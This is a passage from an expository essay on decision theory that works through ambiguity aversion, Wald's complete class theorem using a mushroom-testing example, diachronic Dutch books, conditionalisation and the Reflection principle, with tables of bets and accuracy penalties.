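Many people prefer Bet 1 to Bet 2 and Bet 4 to Bet 3. In both cases they choose the bet whose chances they know, a pattern economists call *ambiguity aversion*. No probabilities fit this pattern, because preferring Bet 1 implies that red is more likely than black, while preferring Bet 4 implies the opposite. The pattern also breaks the sure-thing principle, because Bets 1 and 2 give the same result on yellow, and so do Bets 3 and 4. *On rereading Savage* (Pawitan and Lee, 2021) explains that Savage's axioms treat all uncertainty like ordinary probability and so cannot distinguish objective from subjective chances.

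A set of probabilities can explain the choices. Suppose a person takes seriously any number of black balls from 20 to 40 and values each bet at its lowest expected payoff over that range, a rule known as *maxmin expected utility*. Each winning ball adds $1 to a bet's expected payoff, so Bets 1 to 4 are worth $30, $20, $50 and $60. Baccelli describes the probabilities as depending on the act, as if someone saw which bet the person chose and then refilled the urn to favor the house.

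If this person had to buy and sell at those values, a bookmaker could exploit them by selling them Bet 4 for $60 and buying tickets on black and yellow from them for $20 each. The bookmaker would make $20 whichever ball came out. But the person will sell the ticket on black only for $40, the most it could cost them on average, and the same goes for yellow, so the bookmaker can't make a Dutch book against them at those prices.

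A money pump can work without two-way prices, and the one that worked on Allais's gambles also works on this person. The person will get Bet 3 if a fair coin lands heads and Bet 2 if it lands tails. Before the toss, they can pay $1 to receive no further offers. If they don't, they can pay $2 after the toss to exchange Bet 3 for Bet 4, or Bet 2 for Bet 1. Each exchange is worth $10 to them, so they would accept either one.

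The original holding wins on heads if the ball is red or yellow, and on tails if it is black. After the exchanges, the person would win on tails if the ball is red, and on heads otherwise. The coin toss makes the chance of winning exactly one half in both cases, however many black balls there are. Before the toss, the original holding is worth $45. A person who refuses the first offer ends up with the same chance of winning but $2 less, so the person pays $1 for a holding they could have kept for free.

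Someone could avoid that payment by valuing each side of the coin separately and averaging the two values. They would value the original holding at $35, the average of $50 and $20, and the exchanged bets at $43 after the fee. They would turn down the first offer and pay $2 for an exchange that leaves their overall chance of winning at one half.

The defence used for Allais's preferences also works here. A person who keeps valuing the whole gamble after the toss refuses every offer and pays nothing, but violates decision-tree separability.

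The urn gives a different reason for having the preferences, but no new way to avoid the pump. The person knows that a third of the balls are red and knows much less about the black ones, and a single probability for black would hide that difference. Someone who suspects a trick also has reason to avoid black if the owner of the urn chooses the winning colour. But if the person may toss a coin to choose between black and yellow, their chance of winning is exactly one third, as it is with red, so neither suspicion nor ignorance is a reason to pay extra for a bet on red.

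A defender can instead keep the sure-thing principle and give up Completeness. On this view, the person prefers one bet to another only if every probability in the set favours it. They have a preferential gap between red and black, because red is the better bet for some possible numbers of black balls and black is better for others. They have another gap between Bets 3 and 4. They may pick Bets 1 and 4 every time without preferring either to its alternative. They aren't committed to paying $2 for an exchange, whereas someone who follows the maxmin rule and holds the ticket on black must be willing to pay that much to swap it for red. The relevant threat to someone with gaps is the Precaution Money Pump, and the reply is again a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option already turned down.

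## Undominated policies for acting on evidence

Betting prices and Savage's axioms yield an agent's probabilities at a single moment. An agent that gathers evidence also needs a policy for responding to each possible observation. The statistician Abraham Wald proved the complete class theorem about such policies in the 1940s. It derives Bayesian updating without assuming that the agent has a *prior*, meaning a probability for each state of the world before any evidence arrives.

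In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky calls this theorem the real argument for expected utility, but admits he has no simple demonstration of it. A case with two states and two signals is small enough to work through in full.

### A test for spoiled mushrooms

A cook receives a delivery of mushrooms that is either spoiled (state s1) or fresh (state s2). Throwing it out has a utility of 1 if it is spoiled and 0 if it is fresh. Using it has a utility of 0 if it is spoiled and 1 if it is fresh. A test comes up positive with probability 0.8 if the mushrooms are spoiled and 0.3 if they are fresh. The cook has four policies, with these average utilities in each state:

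| Policy | Spoiled | Fresh |
|---|---|---|
| Always throw out | 1 | 0 |
| Always use | 0 | 1 |
| Follow the test | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Do the opposite | 0.2 | 0.3 |

A cook who follows the test throws the mushrooms out after a positive result and uses them after a negative one. Following the test dominates doing the opposite because it does better in both states. None of the first three policies dominates another.

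If the cook's prior probability that the mushrooms are spoiled is *p*, the expected utilities of the four policies, in the same order, are *p*, 1 − *p*, 0.7 + 0.1*p* and 0.3 − 0.1*p*. Following the test is best when *p* lies between 3/11 and 7/9. Below that range the cook should always use the mushrooms, and above it the cook should always throw them out. Each undominated policy in the table is therefore best for some prior, but no prior makes it best to follow the dominated policy of doing the opposite of what the test indicates.

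### The theorem for finite problems

With finitely many states and finite utilities, and with randomised policies allowed, the theorem has two halves, which Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, state as follows, in statisticians' terms:

- Every undominated policy maximises expected utility for some prior.
- Every policy that maximises expected utility for a prior that gives each state a positive probability is undominated.

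The theorem is named after the *complete class*, a set of policies such that, for every policy outside the set, some policy inside dominates it. An agent therefore loses nothing by considering only the policies in such a set.

The second half fails if the prior rules out a state. Suppose half of all fresh deliveries carry an inspector's certificate and no spoiled ones do. A cook who is certain the mushrooms are spoiled never expects to see a certificate, and so doesn't mind which action the policy assigns to one. For this cook, throwing everything out is as good as throwing out only deliveries without a certificate. But throwing everything out scores (1, 0), while the other policy scores (1, 0.5) and so dominates it.

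In the LessWrong essay *Complete Class*, the AI researcher Abram Demski (2018) says that a policy is undominated if and only if it is optimal for some prior. Demski's proof shows only that every undominated policy is optimal for some prior. The certificate case is a counterexample to the converse, since it includes a dominated policy that is optimal for some prior.

An exact equivalence holds when there are also finitely many signals and actions. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser, 2021) cites a result from David Blackwell and M. A. Girshick's textbook that in such problems every undominated policy is optimal for some prior that gives every state a positive probability. For example, always throwing the mushrooms out is optimal for a cook who is certain that they are spoiled, but also for one who is 90% sure.

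This equivalence can fail when there are infinitely many actions. In an example from a commenter on Demski's essay, someone must state a probability for heads and is penalized by the squared error. Always stating zero is undominated, because any other number does worse on tails. But anyone who gave heads a positive probability would state a positive number, so always stating zero is optimal only for a prior that gives heads probability zero.

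### Why a prior must exist

We can plot each of the cook's policies as a point, with its utility if the mushrooms are spoiled on the horizontal axis and its utility if they are fresh on the vertical axis. Choosing at random between two policies gives a point on the line between them. The achievable points therefore fill a four-sided figure with the four policies at its corners.

If a policy is undominated, no achievable point lies above it and to its right. The separating-line argument that gave weights for apples and oranges then gives a line that touches the figure at that policy and has the whole figure on or below it. The line's slope gives a weight for each state, and as before, none is negative. Scaling these weights to sum to one gives the prior, and under this prior no achievable point has a higher expected utility than the policy.

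Several lines touch the figure at the corner for following the test. One runs along the edge to the point for always using the mushrooms. It falls three units for every eight across, which gives odds of 3 to 8 that the mushrooms are spoiled, or a prior of 3/11. Another runs along the edge to the point for always throwing them out. It falls seven units for every two across, which gives odds of 7 to 2, or a prior of 7/9. The lines between these two give all the priors between 3/11 and 7/9.

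The other half of the theorem can be proved without geometry. If a rival policy did at least as well in every state and better in one, it would have a higher expected utility, because every state has positive prior probability. The original policy then couldn't have been optimal. Shaw (2019), in *Statistical Inference*, uses the same contradiction for a continuous range of states, where the rival must do better across a whole interval.

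### How Bayes's rule appears

So far the cook has compared only whole policies, chosen before the test. The updating comes from rearranging a sum. If *a*(*x*) is the policy's action after signal *x*, π(*s*) is the prior probability of state *s*, and P(*x*|*s*) is the chance of the signal in that state, the policy's expected utility is

Σₓ [ Σₛ π(*s*) P(*x*|*s*) *u*(*a*(*x*), *s*) ]

Each signal has its own bracket, and the action after that signal affects no other bracket. The cook can therefore find the best policy by finding the best action for each signal separately. With an even prior, the weights π(*s*)P(*x*|*s*) are:

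| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Spoiled | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 |
| Fresh | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 |
| Better action | Throw out | Use |
| Probability of spoiled, given the result | 0.40/0.55 = 73% | 0.10/0.45 = 22% |

The last row divides the weight for "spoiled" by the total for its column. That is Bayes's rule, and the result is the *posterior* probability. Dividing a column by its total doesn't change which action is better, so the best policy does after each signal what the posterior recommends. (The prior must give the signal a positive probability, or there is nothing to divide by.)

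At a prior of 3/11, a positive result brings the probability of spoiled mushrooms to one half, so the cook is indifferent about which action to take. A negative result does the same at a prior of 7/9. If the prior is below 3/11 or above 7/9, neither result changes the cook's choice.

The rearrangement requires that what happens after one signal doesn't depend on what the agent would have done after another. The predictor who pays $1M on heads only to agents that would give up $50 on tails breaks this condition. The theorem still supplies a prior under which the policy of giving up the $50 maximizes expected utility, but an agent that sees tails, updates and considers only what it can still get will refuse to give up the money.

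### One problem or many

A policy can fit a prior even if the agent has no opinion about the states. Suppose the cook wants to make the lower of the two utilities as high as possible. The best policy is then to follow the test with probability 10/11 and otherwise use the mushrooms, which yields 8/11, or about 0.727, in each state. This policy is undominated, so it fits a prior, in this case 3/11.

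But 3/11 reflects the test's accuracy, not the cook's beliefs about the delivery. Suppose a second test comes up positive with probability 0.7 if the mushrooms are spoiled and 0.2 if they are fresh. The same cautious cook would follow this test with probability 10/11 and otherwise throw the mushrooms out. That again yields 8/11 in each state, but now the prior that fits is 8/11. The weights rationalise a choice that the agent may have made in some other way, as jessicata objects on a related point in a comment on Demski's essay.

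If a fair coin decides which of the two tests the kitchen runs, the two cautious policies still yield 0.727 in each state. Following whichever test comes up yields 0.75 in each state, the average of 0.8 and 0.7. The pair of cautious policies is dominated because no single prior fits both. So the theorem constrains an agent more when one policy covers more of its decisions, and constrains it little when it treats each decision as a separate problem.

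The same gap can arise over time. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes with No Shame*, point out that a forecaster's rule may be undominated at each sample size but optimal for a different prior each time, so no single prior fits the whole sequence.

They also describe a natural forecasting rule that is dominated even at a single sample size. Suppose the cook forecasts each delivery from one supplier by stating the share of past deliveries that were spoiled, and the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the cook gave to what happens. After three spoiled deliveries out of three, the forecast is 100%, and if the next delivery is fresh the penalty is infinite. Adding half a delivery to both the spoiled and fresh counts changes the forecast to 3.5/4, or 87.5%. Whatever the true rate of spoilage between 0 and 1, the expected penalty is infinite for the plain share and finite for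 the adjusted share. The adjusted share is also the best forecast for a particular prior over the rate. This argument depends on the infinite penalty and would fail if the penalty were capped.

### Judging behaviour from outside

An observer who sees an agent's actions but not its policy can easily find fault where there is none. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (de Oliveira and Lamba, 2025) gives the example of a CEO who can invest in a project in two rounds that cost 1 each. If both rounds are funded, the project returns 4 in good conditions and nothing in bad ones. The CEO pays for the first round and then pulls out, which loses 1 whether conditions are good or bad, whereas not investing at all would have lost nothing.

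The policy behind this may still be sound. If the probability of good conditions is one half, and reliable news arrives after the first round, investing and then pulling out if the news is bad has an expected gain of (0.5 × 2) − (0.5 × 1) = 0.5. The policy is worth starting as long as the probability of good conditions is at least one third. So if more than two thirds of CEOs in this position pulled out after one round, no prior and no pattern of news could explain it.

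In the static case, if an action isn't optimal for any belief, some random mixture of other actions is strictly better in every state. De Oliveira and Lamba extend this to sequences of actions. They prove that no prior and flow of information can justify a sequence if and only if a single rule for deviating from it improves on it in every state, without making the agent worse off on any other path. The rule may use only information the agent already has.

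For example, a firm can back one of two technologies now, for a payoff of 5 if it picks the right one and 3 if it doesn't, or wait and receive only 70% of either payoff. Waiting yields at most 3.5, while tossing a coin now yields 4 on average whichever technology is right, so no news the firm might have expected can justify the delay. If waiting preserved at least 80% of the payoff, news that revealed the right technology could justify waiting.

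### Beliefs mixed with stakes

Under the cook's utilities, the two possible mistakes are equally bad. Suppose instead that serving spoiled mushrooms is ten times as bad as wasting fresh ones, so that every utility in the spoiled column is ten times as large. The order within each column stays the same, so each policy still dominates the same policies as before. But following the test is now optimal for priors between 3/83 and 7/27 (roughly 4% to 26%), a range that doesn't overlap with the earlier one of 27% to 78%.

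Only the product of the prior and the scale of utility in each state affects the choice, so someone who watched the cook follow the test couldn't tell whether the cook thought spoilage fairly likely or merely dreaded it. Savage's probabilities have the same weakness, but an explicit assumption that outcomes are worth the same in every state removes this ambiguity. Dominance never compares a gain in one state with a loss in another, so the complete class theorem can't separate the prior from the scale of utility.

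In the discussion under the essay, Demski considers treating the weights as a "caring measure" of how much the agent cares about what happens in each possible world. Demski also observes that the proof doesn't require the states to be possibilities. If each "state" is a person, and a policy's scores are the utilities of different people, the same geometry shows that an undominated group decision maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. For John and David's pizza committee, the weights would measure each member's influence rather than probabilities.

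### What the theorem assumes

Wald's result needs no prior, but it does need several other things:

- The agent has a utility for each action in each state, and within a state it values a chancy result at its expected utility.
- The agent knows how likely each signal is in each state.
- The agent can choose between policies at random.
- The number of states is finite, or the problem is well behaved in ways that replace finiteness.
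- The agent fixes its policy in advance, and whether it later keeps to the policy is a separate question.

Randomisation matters for the same reason as with Alice's four apples and four oranges. In Demski's example, three actions score (2, 2), (1, 10) and (10, 1) in two states. The first is not optimal under any prior. Neither of the other two dominates it alone, but a coin toss between them does, averaging 5.5 in each state. Unlike Alice, the agent has reason to value the coin toss at its average because the scores are utilities, provided that it already obeys von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms within each state.

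Demski still prefers this theorem to money pumps and Dutch books. In those arguments, the case against an agent's decisions depends on a swindle the agent may never encounter, whereas an agent with a dominated policy has a better policy available in the problem it faces. Demski therefore tries to remove the assumptions that already involve probability.

We can drop the assumption of known signal probabilities if the states describe the test result as well as the mushrooms. There are then four states, such as "spoiled, but the test comes up negative", and the test result is certain in each. But without the known error rates, the theorem no longer excludes any of the four policies. For example, doing the opposite of what the test indicates scores 1 in the two states where the test misleads, while following the test scores 0 there. Neither policy dominates the other, so a cook who thought the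 test was usually wrong could rationally do the opposite of what it indicates.

Demski proposes to remove the assumption about utilities by making coin tosses part of the state too, and says that any violation of Independence then amounts to passing up a change that improves some states and makes none worse. Demski only sketches this argument. It relies on a theorem by Marcus Pivato about *separable* preferences, so it assumes the principle that the game show contestant with Allais's preferences rejects.

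### Infinitely many states

With infinitely many states, an undominated policy need not be optimal for any prior. Suppose someone estimates a quantity that could be any real number from one measurement with normally distributed error, and is penalized by the squared error of the estimate. According to Duanmu and Roy, reporting the measurement itself is undominated but not optimal for any prior. For example, under a normal prior centred on zero, with 99 times the variance of the measurement error, the best estimate after a reading of 10 is 9.9. Flatter priors of this kind give estimates closer to 10, but never exactly 10.

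One response is to allow policies that are limits of optimal ones, but some of those are dominated. Charles Stein showed this for estimating several unrelated quantities at once, when the penalty is the total squared error. *Larry Brown's Work on Admissibility* (Johnstone, 2019) describes Brown's proof that estimators treating all locations alike are quite generally dominated in three or more dimensions.

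Other repairs restrict the problem or broaden what counts as a prior. Wald required a compact state space, such as a closed and bounded interval, and strong continuity conditions. Duanmu and Roy prove that if the state space is compact and every policy's score varies continuously with the state, a policy is optimal for some prior exactly when no other policy beats it by a fixed margin in every state. Statisticians have also used "improper" priors, which spread an infinite total weight over the whole number line, and priors that are additive only for finitely many events at a time.

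Duanmu and colleagues recover an exact match without any continuity or compactness conditions by allowing infinitesimal probabilities, which are positive but smaller than every ordinary positive number. A policy is undominated exactly when it is optimal, among ordinary policies, for a prior that gives every state at least an infinitesimal probability. They use this result to settle an open question in statistics, showing that a well-known method for combining two samples with a common mean is undominated within a certain class of unbiased estimators. But these priors can't come from betting prices in ordinary money, because a $1 ticket on a state with infinitesimal probability is worth less than any fraction of a cent.

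## Updating beliefs when evidence arrives

The complete class theorem is about policies that an agent chooses before it sees any evidence. A cook who has just seen a positive test has to decide what to believe now, and may wonder whether yesterday's probabilities should still guide that decision.

*Conditionalisation* is the rule that, on learning E, the new probability of H is the old probability of H given E. Suppose that today, before the test, the cook would pay a certain price for a bet on spoiled mushrooms that is called off unless the test is positive. Under conditionalisation, the cook will pay the same price tomorrow, after a positive result, for an ordinary bet on spoiled mushrooms. An ordinary Dutch book argument fixes today's price, but fixing tomorrow's takes further premises.

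### The price of a conditional bet

If the condition of a conditional bet fails, the seller returns the stake. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives an example with three tickets. Let E be a positive test and H be spoiled mushrooms, and suppose the cook sets these prices:

1. $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 if E happens.
2. $0.70 for a ticket that pays $1 if H is true, with a refund if E doesn't happen.
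3. $0.20 for a ticket that pays $1 if E and H both happen.

The third ticket is too cheap, since 0.6 × 0.7 is 0.42. A bookmaker sells the cook ten of each of the first two tickets and buys ten of the third. The bookmaker's gains are:

| | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not E | +$6 | $0 | −$2 | +$4 |
| E but not H | −$4 | +$7 | −$2 | +$1 |
| E and H | −$4 | −$3 | +$8 | +$1 |

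To see why only $0.42 will do, notice that the cook could build the conditional ticket from unconditional ones. One ticket on "E and H" together with 0.7 of a ticket on "not E" pays $1 if both happen, $0.70 if E doesn't happen, and nothing otherwise. Those are exactly the payouts of the conditional ticket, counting the refund. If *x* is the price of E, *y* the conditional price and *z* the price of "E and H", the two ways of buying the same payouts cost the same only if

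*y* = *z* + *y*(1 − *x*), and so *z* = *xy*

Many textbooks define the probability of H given E as *z*/*x*. Fuchs and Schack (2018) point out in *Bayesian Conditioning, the Reflection Principle, and Quantum Decoherence* that the formula is a theorem here, because the conditional ticket has its own price.

The cook sets all three prices at the same time, before the test. The philosopher Ian Hacking observed in 1967 that no argument of this kind establishes what the cook should believe afterwards. A cook who pays $0.70 for the conditional ticket today, and then prices a ticket on spoiled mushrooms at $0.30 after a positive result, has broken none of the rules given so far.

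### Buying high and selling low

The philosopher David Lewis found an argument that connects the two days. In *Why conditionalize?* (online edition 2010), he recalls writing the paper in 1972 as a course handout. He thought the argument was well known but couldn't find it in print. Paul Teller published it in 1973 with Lewis's permission.

Suppose a cook puts the probability of spoiled mushrooms at 0.4 and the probability of a positive test at 0.5. The cook considers the test informative: the probability of spoiled mushrooms is 0.6 given a positive result and 0.2 given a negative one. But the cook is stubborn and will stay at 0.4 whatever the test shows. A bookmaker who knows this arranges three trades:

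1. Today, the cook pays $0.60 for a conditional ticket that pays $1 if the mushrooms are spoiled, with a refund if the test is negative.
2. Today, the cook pays $0.10 for a ticket that pays $0.20 if the test is positive.
3. Tomorrow, if the test is positive, the cook sells the bookmaker a $1 ticket on spoiled mushrooms for $0.40.

Every trade is fair by the cook's probabilities at the time. The results are:

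| | Conditional ticket | Side ticket | Ticket sold tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, spoiled | +$0.40 | +$0.10 | −$0.60 | −$0.10 |
| Positive, fresh | −$0.60 | +$0.10 | +$0.40 | −$0.10 |
| Negative | $0 | −$0.10 | no trade | −$0.10 |

After a positive result, the cook has in effect bought a ticket for $0.60 and sold it back for $0.40. The side ticket spreads that loss over both results, so the cook also loses when the test is negative. The loss is the probability of E times the gap between the two prices, here 0.5 × $0.20 = $0.10. If the cook planned to move to a probability above 0.6 instead, the bookmaker would take the other side of every trade.

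Brian Skyrms proved the converse in 1987, showing that nobody can make such a book against an agent that obeys the laws of probability and conditionalises. The reason is much the same as for bets at a single moment. A conditionalising cook will price tomorrow's bets at 0.6 or 0.2, depending on the test result, and these are the prices the cook considers fair today for the same bets conditional on each result. So every bet in the series, including those still to come, has an expected value of zero today, and together the bets can't guarantee a loss.

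The Lewis–Teller argument keeps the earlier assumptions about betting, such as a single price for buying and selling. It adds these:

- The agent will respond to evidence by a rule fixed in advance, and the bookmaker knows the rule.
- The possible pieces of evidence form a partition, so that the agent learns exactly one of them.
- The agent becomes certain of what it learns and is never mistaken about it.
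- The evidence had a positive probability beforehand.
- The agent's values stay the same. A cook who badly needed cash tomorrow might sell the ticket for $0.40 without having changed any belief.

The bookmaker needs to see the test result, but so does the cook, so the loss doesn't come from inside information.

### Agents that announce no rule

The first added premise has attracted the most criticism. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen accepts that anyone who follows a rule for changing their opinions should follow conditionalisation, but denies that a rational person must follow any rule. *Dutch book arguments and consistency* agrees that someone who chooses new probabilities only after learning the evidence isn't open to a Dutch book, however they choose them.

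Fuchs and Schack compare two investors. The first buys 500 shares at $20 each, reconsiders overnight and sells them at $18, losing $1,000 without having done anything foolish. The second foolishly buys at $20 while already certain of valuing the shares at $18 the next day. The Lewis–Teller argument applies only to people like the second investor.

Changing one's mind in a way that violates conditionalisation can look sensible. Fuchs and Schack imagine a physicist who measures 4,000 photons, recording each as a 0 or a 1, and who initially regards the order of the results as irrelevant. About half the results are ones, so conditionalisation recommends nearly even odds on the next photon. Then the physicist notices that the results match the first 4,000 binary digits of pi. It would be strange not to bet heavily that the next result will match the next binary digit of pi.

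The example counts more against the physicist's starting probabilities than against conditionalisation. Under those probabilities, this exact sequence had a chance of about one in 10¹²⁰⁶. If the physicist had given a prank involving the digits of pi even a one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ chance, conditionalising would now make the prank almost certain. But no one can list every strange possibility beforehand, and an agent that overlooked one may have good reason to depart from its old conditional probabilities.

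An agent whose plan for updating is slightly vague can still face a sure loss. Suppose the cook has no exact rule but will certainly price a ticket on spoiled mushrooms between $0.30 and $0.50 after a positive test. The bookmaker sells the cook the conditional ticket for $0.60 as before, offers to buy a ticket back tomorrow for $0.50 if the test is positive, and charges $0.05 for a side ticket that pays $0.10 if the test is positive. The cook loses five cents in every case. To avoid a sure loss, the cook must leave open the possibility of a price at or above $0.60. If the price might land anywhere from $0.30 to $0.80, no bookmaker can be sure of a profit.

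Richard Pettigrew generalised the idea in a theorem published in 2023. As Catonini and Lanzani (2022) describe it in *A Dutch-book trap for misspecification*, an agent is open to a Dutch book exactly when its present probabilities aren't a weighted average of those it might have later. (They add that one part of the theorem fails when some discoveries rule out states altogether.) So van Fraassen's escape works only for people who can't predict their own reactions very well.

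### Seeing the bets coming

A cook who knows the bookmaker's whole plan might refuse the first two tickets. Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher argued that people with this kind of foresight can avoid Dutch books spread over time. Skyrms replied in 1993 by describing a persistent bookmaker who, much like the dean, repeats every refused offer.

Suppose the bookmaker will offer to buy the ticket on spoiled mushrooms tomorrow whether or not the cook buys anything today, and adds a one-cent bonus for the cook to each trade. The cook can predict that they will sell that ticket if the test is positive. Refusing today's tickets won't prevent the sale, and each of today's tickets is now slightly better than fair. So the cook buys both, and ends up seven cents poorer if the test is positive and eight cents poorer if it is negative. Rabinowicz, in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books*, adds that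 this reasoning doesn't require backward induction. The cook only has to believe that today's choice will not affect tomorrow's offer or their response to it.

In *Money Pumps and Diachronic Books* (2002; online edition 2022), Levi argues that neither these books nor money pumps prove their conclusions. An agent offered a Dutch book at a single moment could refuse the whole package and be better off in every case. The stubborn cook never has that option. Today the cook can refuse only two of the three trades, and can predict tomorrow's sale but can't prevent it. According to Rabinowicz, Levi regards the loss as a tax on the cook's way of changing opinions, which doesn't make the cook irrational. He says the same about cyclic preferences and the money pump with repeated offers.

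Rabinowicz replies that we can give the agent the missing option. For example, a cook might be able to settle all three choices today but take each offer as it comes. This cook can refuse everything, as in the one-moment case, but still loses money. Someone whose prices for onion and pineapple don't add up likewise loses money only because they judge each ticket separately.

Rabinowicz concludes from this that Dutch books and money pumps both identify the conditions an agent must meet if it wants to decide one thing at a time without risking a sure loss. The reason to meet them is stronger when bets are spread over time, because committing to a series of future choices is usually harder than considering several present ones together. But that reason is one of convenience, and an agent might have better reasons to violate the conditions.

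Levi's complaint also makes the stubborn cook harder to defend. If the cook has no control over tomorrow's opinion, it is hard to call staying at 0.4 a policy the cook has adopted, but if the cook does have control, a better policy was available.

### Disagreeing with oneself

David Christensen compares the cook's two opinions with those of two different people. Suppose a husband prices a ticket on rain at $0.60 and his wife prices it at $0.40. A bookmaker sells the ticket to him and buys one from her, and their joint bank account loses $0.20 whether or not it rains. Nobody would conclude that either of them is irrational, or that spouses must have the same opinions. Christensen thinks that one person's opinions at different times don't have to agree either.

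Fuchs and Schack accept the comparison but draw the opposite conclusion. They say a couple who share an account should notice the danger and discuss it, after which one may give way or both may compromise. That is sound advice about their money, but it doesn't show that either spouse's opinion was unreasonable. The couple could protect their savings just as well by agreeing not to bet.

A better reply is that a person's earlier and later selves need to fit together more closely than the members of a couple do. Briggs (2009) argues in *Distorted Reflection* that people could neither draw inferences nor make plans if their earlier and later selves fitted together no better than two strangers. An agent should be free to change its mind, but not to adopt a policy of changing it in ways that make no sense given its current beliefs. The stubborn cook has such a policy, because before the test the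 cook thinks a positive result makes spoilage more likely, yet already intends to treat it as irrelevant.

### Trusting one's later opinions

Van Fraassen used a similar series of bets in 1984 to defend the *Reflection principle*. Under this principle, an agent's probability for H, given that its later probability for H will be *q*, should be *q*. Today's probability should therefore equal the average of the probabilities the agent might have later, weighted by how likely each is. A cook who will conditionalise satisfies this, since (0.5 × 0.6) + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.4.

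Rabinowicz gives a Dutch book against an agent that violates Reflection. The agent thinks there is a one-in-five chance that its probability for A will fall to a half or less by tomorrow. Its present probability for A, conditional on that fall, is three quarters. Today it pays 1 for a ticket worth 5 if the fall occurs, and 15 for a ticket worth 20 if A is true, refundable if the fall doesn't occur. If the fall occurs, it sells the second ticket back for 10. The agent loses 1 in every case.

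Yet it is easy to think of people who should violate Reflection. Briggs collects six kinds of counterexample, among them these:

- You are about to take a drug that will make you 99% sure you can fly by flapping your arms. Reflection tells you to be 99% sure now.
- You are eating spaghetti. You will have forgotten this meal after a while, and will then give spaghetti a probability of 10%, because you eat it one night in ten. Reflection tells you to doubt what is on your plate.
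- A magician friend could persuade you of anything. You are 90% sure that he knows how a coin landed, but you expect him to make you certain of it. His eloquence is no reason to be certain now.

Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock treat Reflection as a description of a mildly idealised person who sometimes overrates evidence and sometimes underrates it, but expects the errors to cancel out. The spaghetti eater doesn't expect this, with good reason. Fuchs and Schack say that Reflection can only be used to detect a clash between present and expected future beliefs, not to decide how to remove it. Someone sober may think they have a 1% chance of an accident if they drive home drunk, but know that once drunk they will put the chance at one in a million. They can decide not to drink or give their car keys to a friend. Handing over the keys is wise, but it changes neither estimate, and there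 was nothing wrong with the sober one.

In *Diachronic Rationality*, Maher (1992) concludes that rationality doesn't require Reflection and that the Dutch book argument for it is fallacious. Van Fraassen (1995) answers his critics with a more general treatment that doesn't rely on Dutch books.

If Reflection isn't a requirement, the Lewis–Teller argument is in doubt too, because it uses nearly the same bets. Briggs therefore looks for a difference between the two arguments. A cook who will conditionalise on true evidence, and is certain of this, must obey Reflection. Suppose the cook considers the possibility that their probability for some claim will be 0.6 tomorrow. That will happen only if the cook learns something on which today's conditional probability for the claim is 0.6, so today's probability for the claim, given that tomorrow's will be 0.6, is also 0.6. Briggs calls this restricted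 principle Qualified Reflection and derives it from the laws of probability, assuming that the cook knows their own present opinions, that the evidence forms a partition and that the cook is certain conditionalisation is the right rule. An agent that is nearly certain it will conditionalise should come close to obeying Reflection.

On this account, the drug taker and the spaghetti eater lose money because they rightly doubt their future selves. Briggs calls this self-doubt and distinguishes it from the stubborn cook's incoherence. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* objects that the "suppositional test" Briggs uses to tell the two apart sets too strict a standard for coherence and counts some cases of self-doubt as incoherent.

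The stubborn cook violates Reflection, even though the cook gives spoiled mushrooms a probability of 0.4 today and is certain of doing the same tomorrow. Reflection applies to every proposition, including "the test is positive and the mushrooms are spoiled". The cook gives that proposition a probability of 0.30 today. Tomorrow the cook will give it 0.40 after a positive result and 0 after a negative one, which averages only 0.20. Fuchs and Schack show that Reflection leads to conditionalisation if each possible later probability corresponds to exactly one piece of evidence. That condition holds here, because only a positive result leads to 0.40. Today's probability for the same proposition, given a positive result, is 0.60, so a cook who keeps today's probabilities and obeys Reflection must plan to move to 0.60 if the test is positive.

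### Accuracy instead of money

Some philosophers defend conditionalisation by considering how close an agent's probabilities come to the truth, without appealing to bets. In 2006 Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved that an agent that wants to be accurate should, judging by its current probabilities, plan to conditionalise.

The squared error is a common measure of inaccuracy. A forecast *x* that the mushrooms are spoiled gets a penalty of (1 − *x*)² if they are and *x*² if they aren't. Given a positive test, the stubborn cook's expected penalty today for a forecast of *x* is

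0.6(1 − *x*)² + 0.4*x*² = 0.24 + (*x* − 0.6)²

This is lowest at *x* = 0.6, the conditional probability. By the same reasoning, the best forecast after a negative result is 0.2. Planning to conditionalise has an expected penalty of 0.20 overall, compared with 0.24 for staying at 0.4. Planning to conditionalise also minimises the expected penalty under every other measure of inaccuracy that is *strictly proper*, meaning that agents always expect their own probability to score better than any other.

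The argument assumes the cook's present probabilities, because it uses them to calculate the expectations. In 2020, R. A. Briggs and Richard Pettigrew gave a dominance argument that does not make this assumption. They score an agent's present probabilities and its planned later ones together. If the agent does not plan to conditionalise, some other combination of present probabilities and plan scores better however things turn out. No combination that includes a plan to conditionalise is dominated in this way.

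The cook's case illustrates this with three possibilities: positive and spoiled, positive and fresh, and negative. The penalty is the sum of the squared errors in all three probabilities, counted once before the test and once after it. After a negative result, both cooks below are certain that the result is negative, so they incur no further penalty.

| | Positive, spoiled | Positive, fresh | Negative |
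|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn cook, before the test | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Stubborn cook, after a positive | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Total penalty if this is the truth | 1.500 | 1.300 | 0.380 |
| Rival cook, before the test | 0.235 | 0.265 | 0.50 |
| Rival cook, after a positive | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Total penalty if this is the truth | 1.467 | 1.287 | 0.375 |

The rival cook conditionalises, since 0.235/0.5 is 0.47, and has a lower penalty in every column. But the rival also starts from different probabilities. If the stubborn cook kept the original probabilities and conditionalised on them, the total penalty for fresh mushrooms after a positive test would rise from 1.3 to 1.7. So the dominance argument shows that the stubborn cook's opinions and plan don't fit together, but not that the plan should change. A cook with good evidence for the original probabilities has to combine that evidence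 with the argument from expected accuracy.

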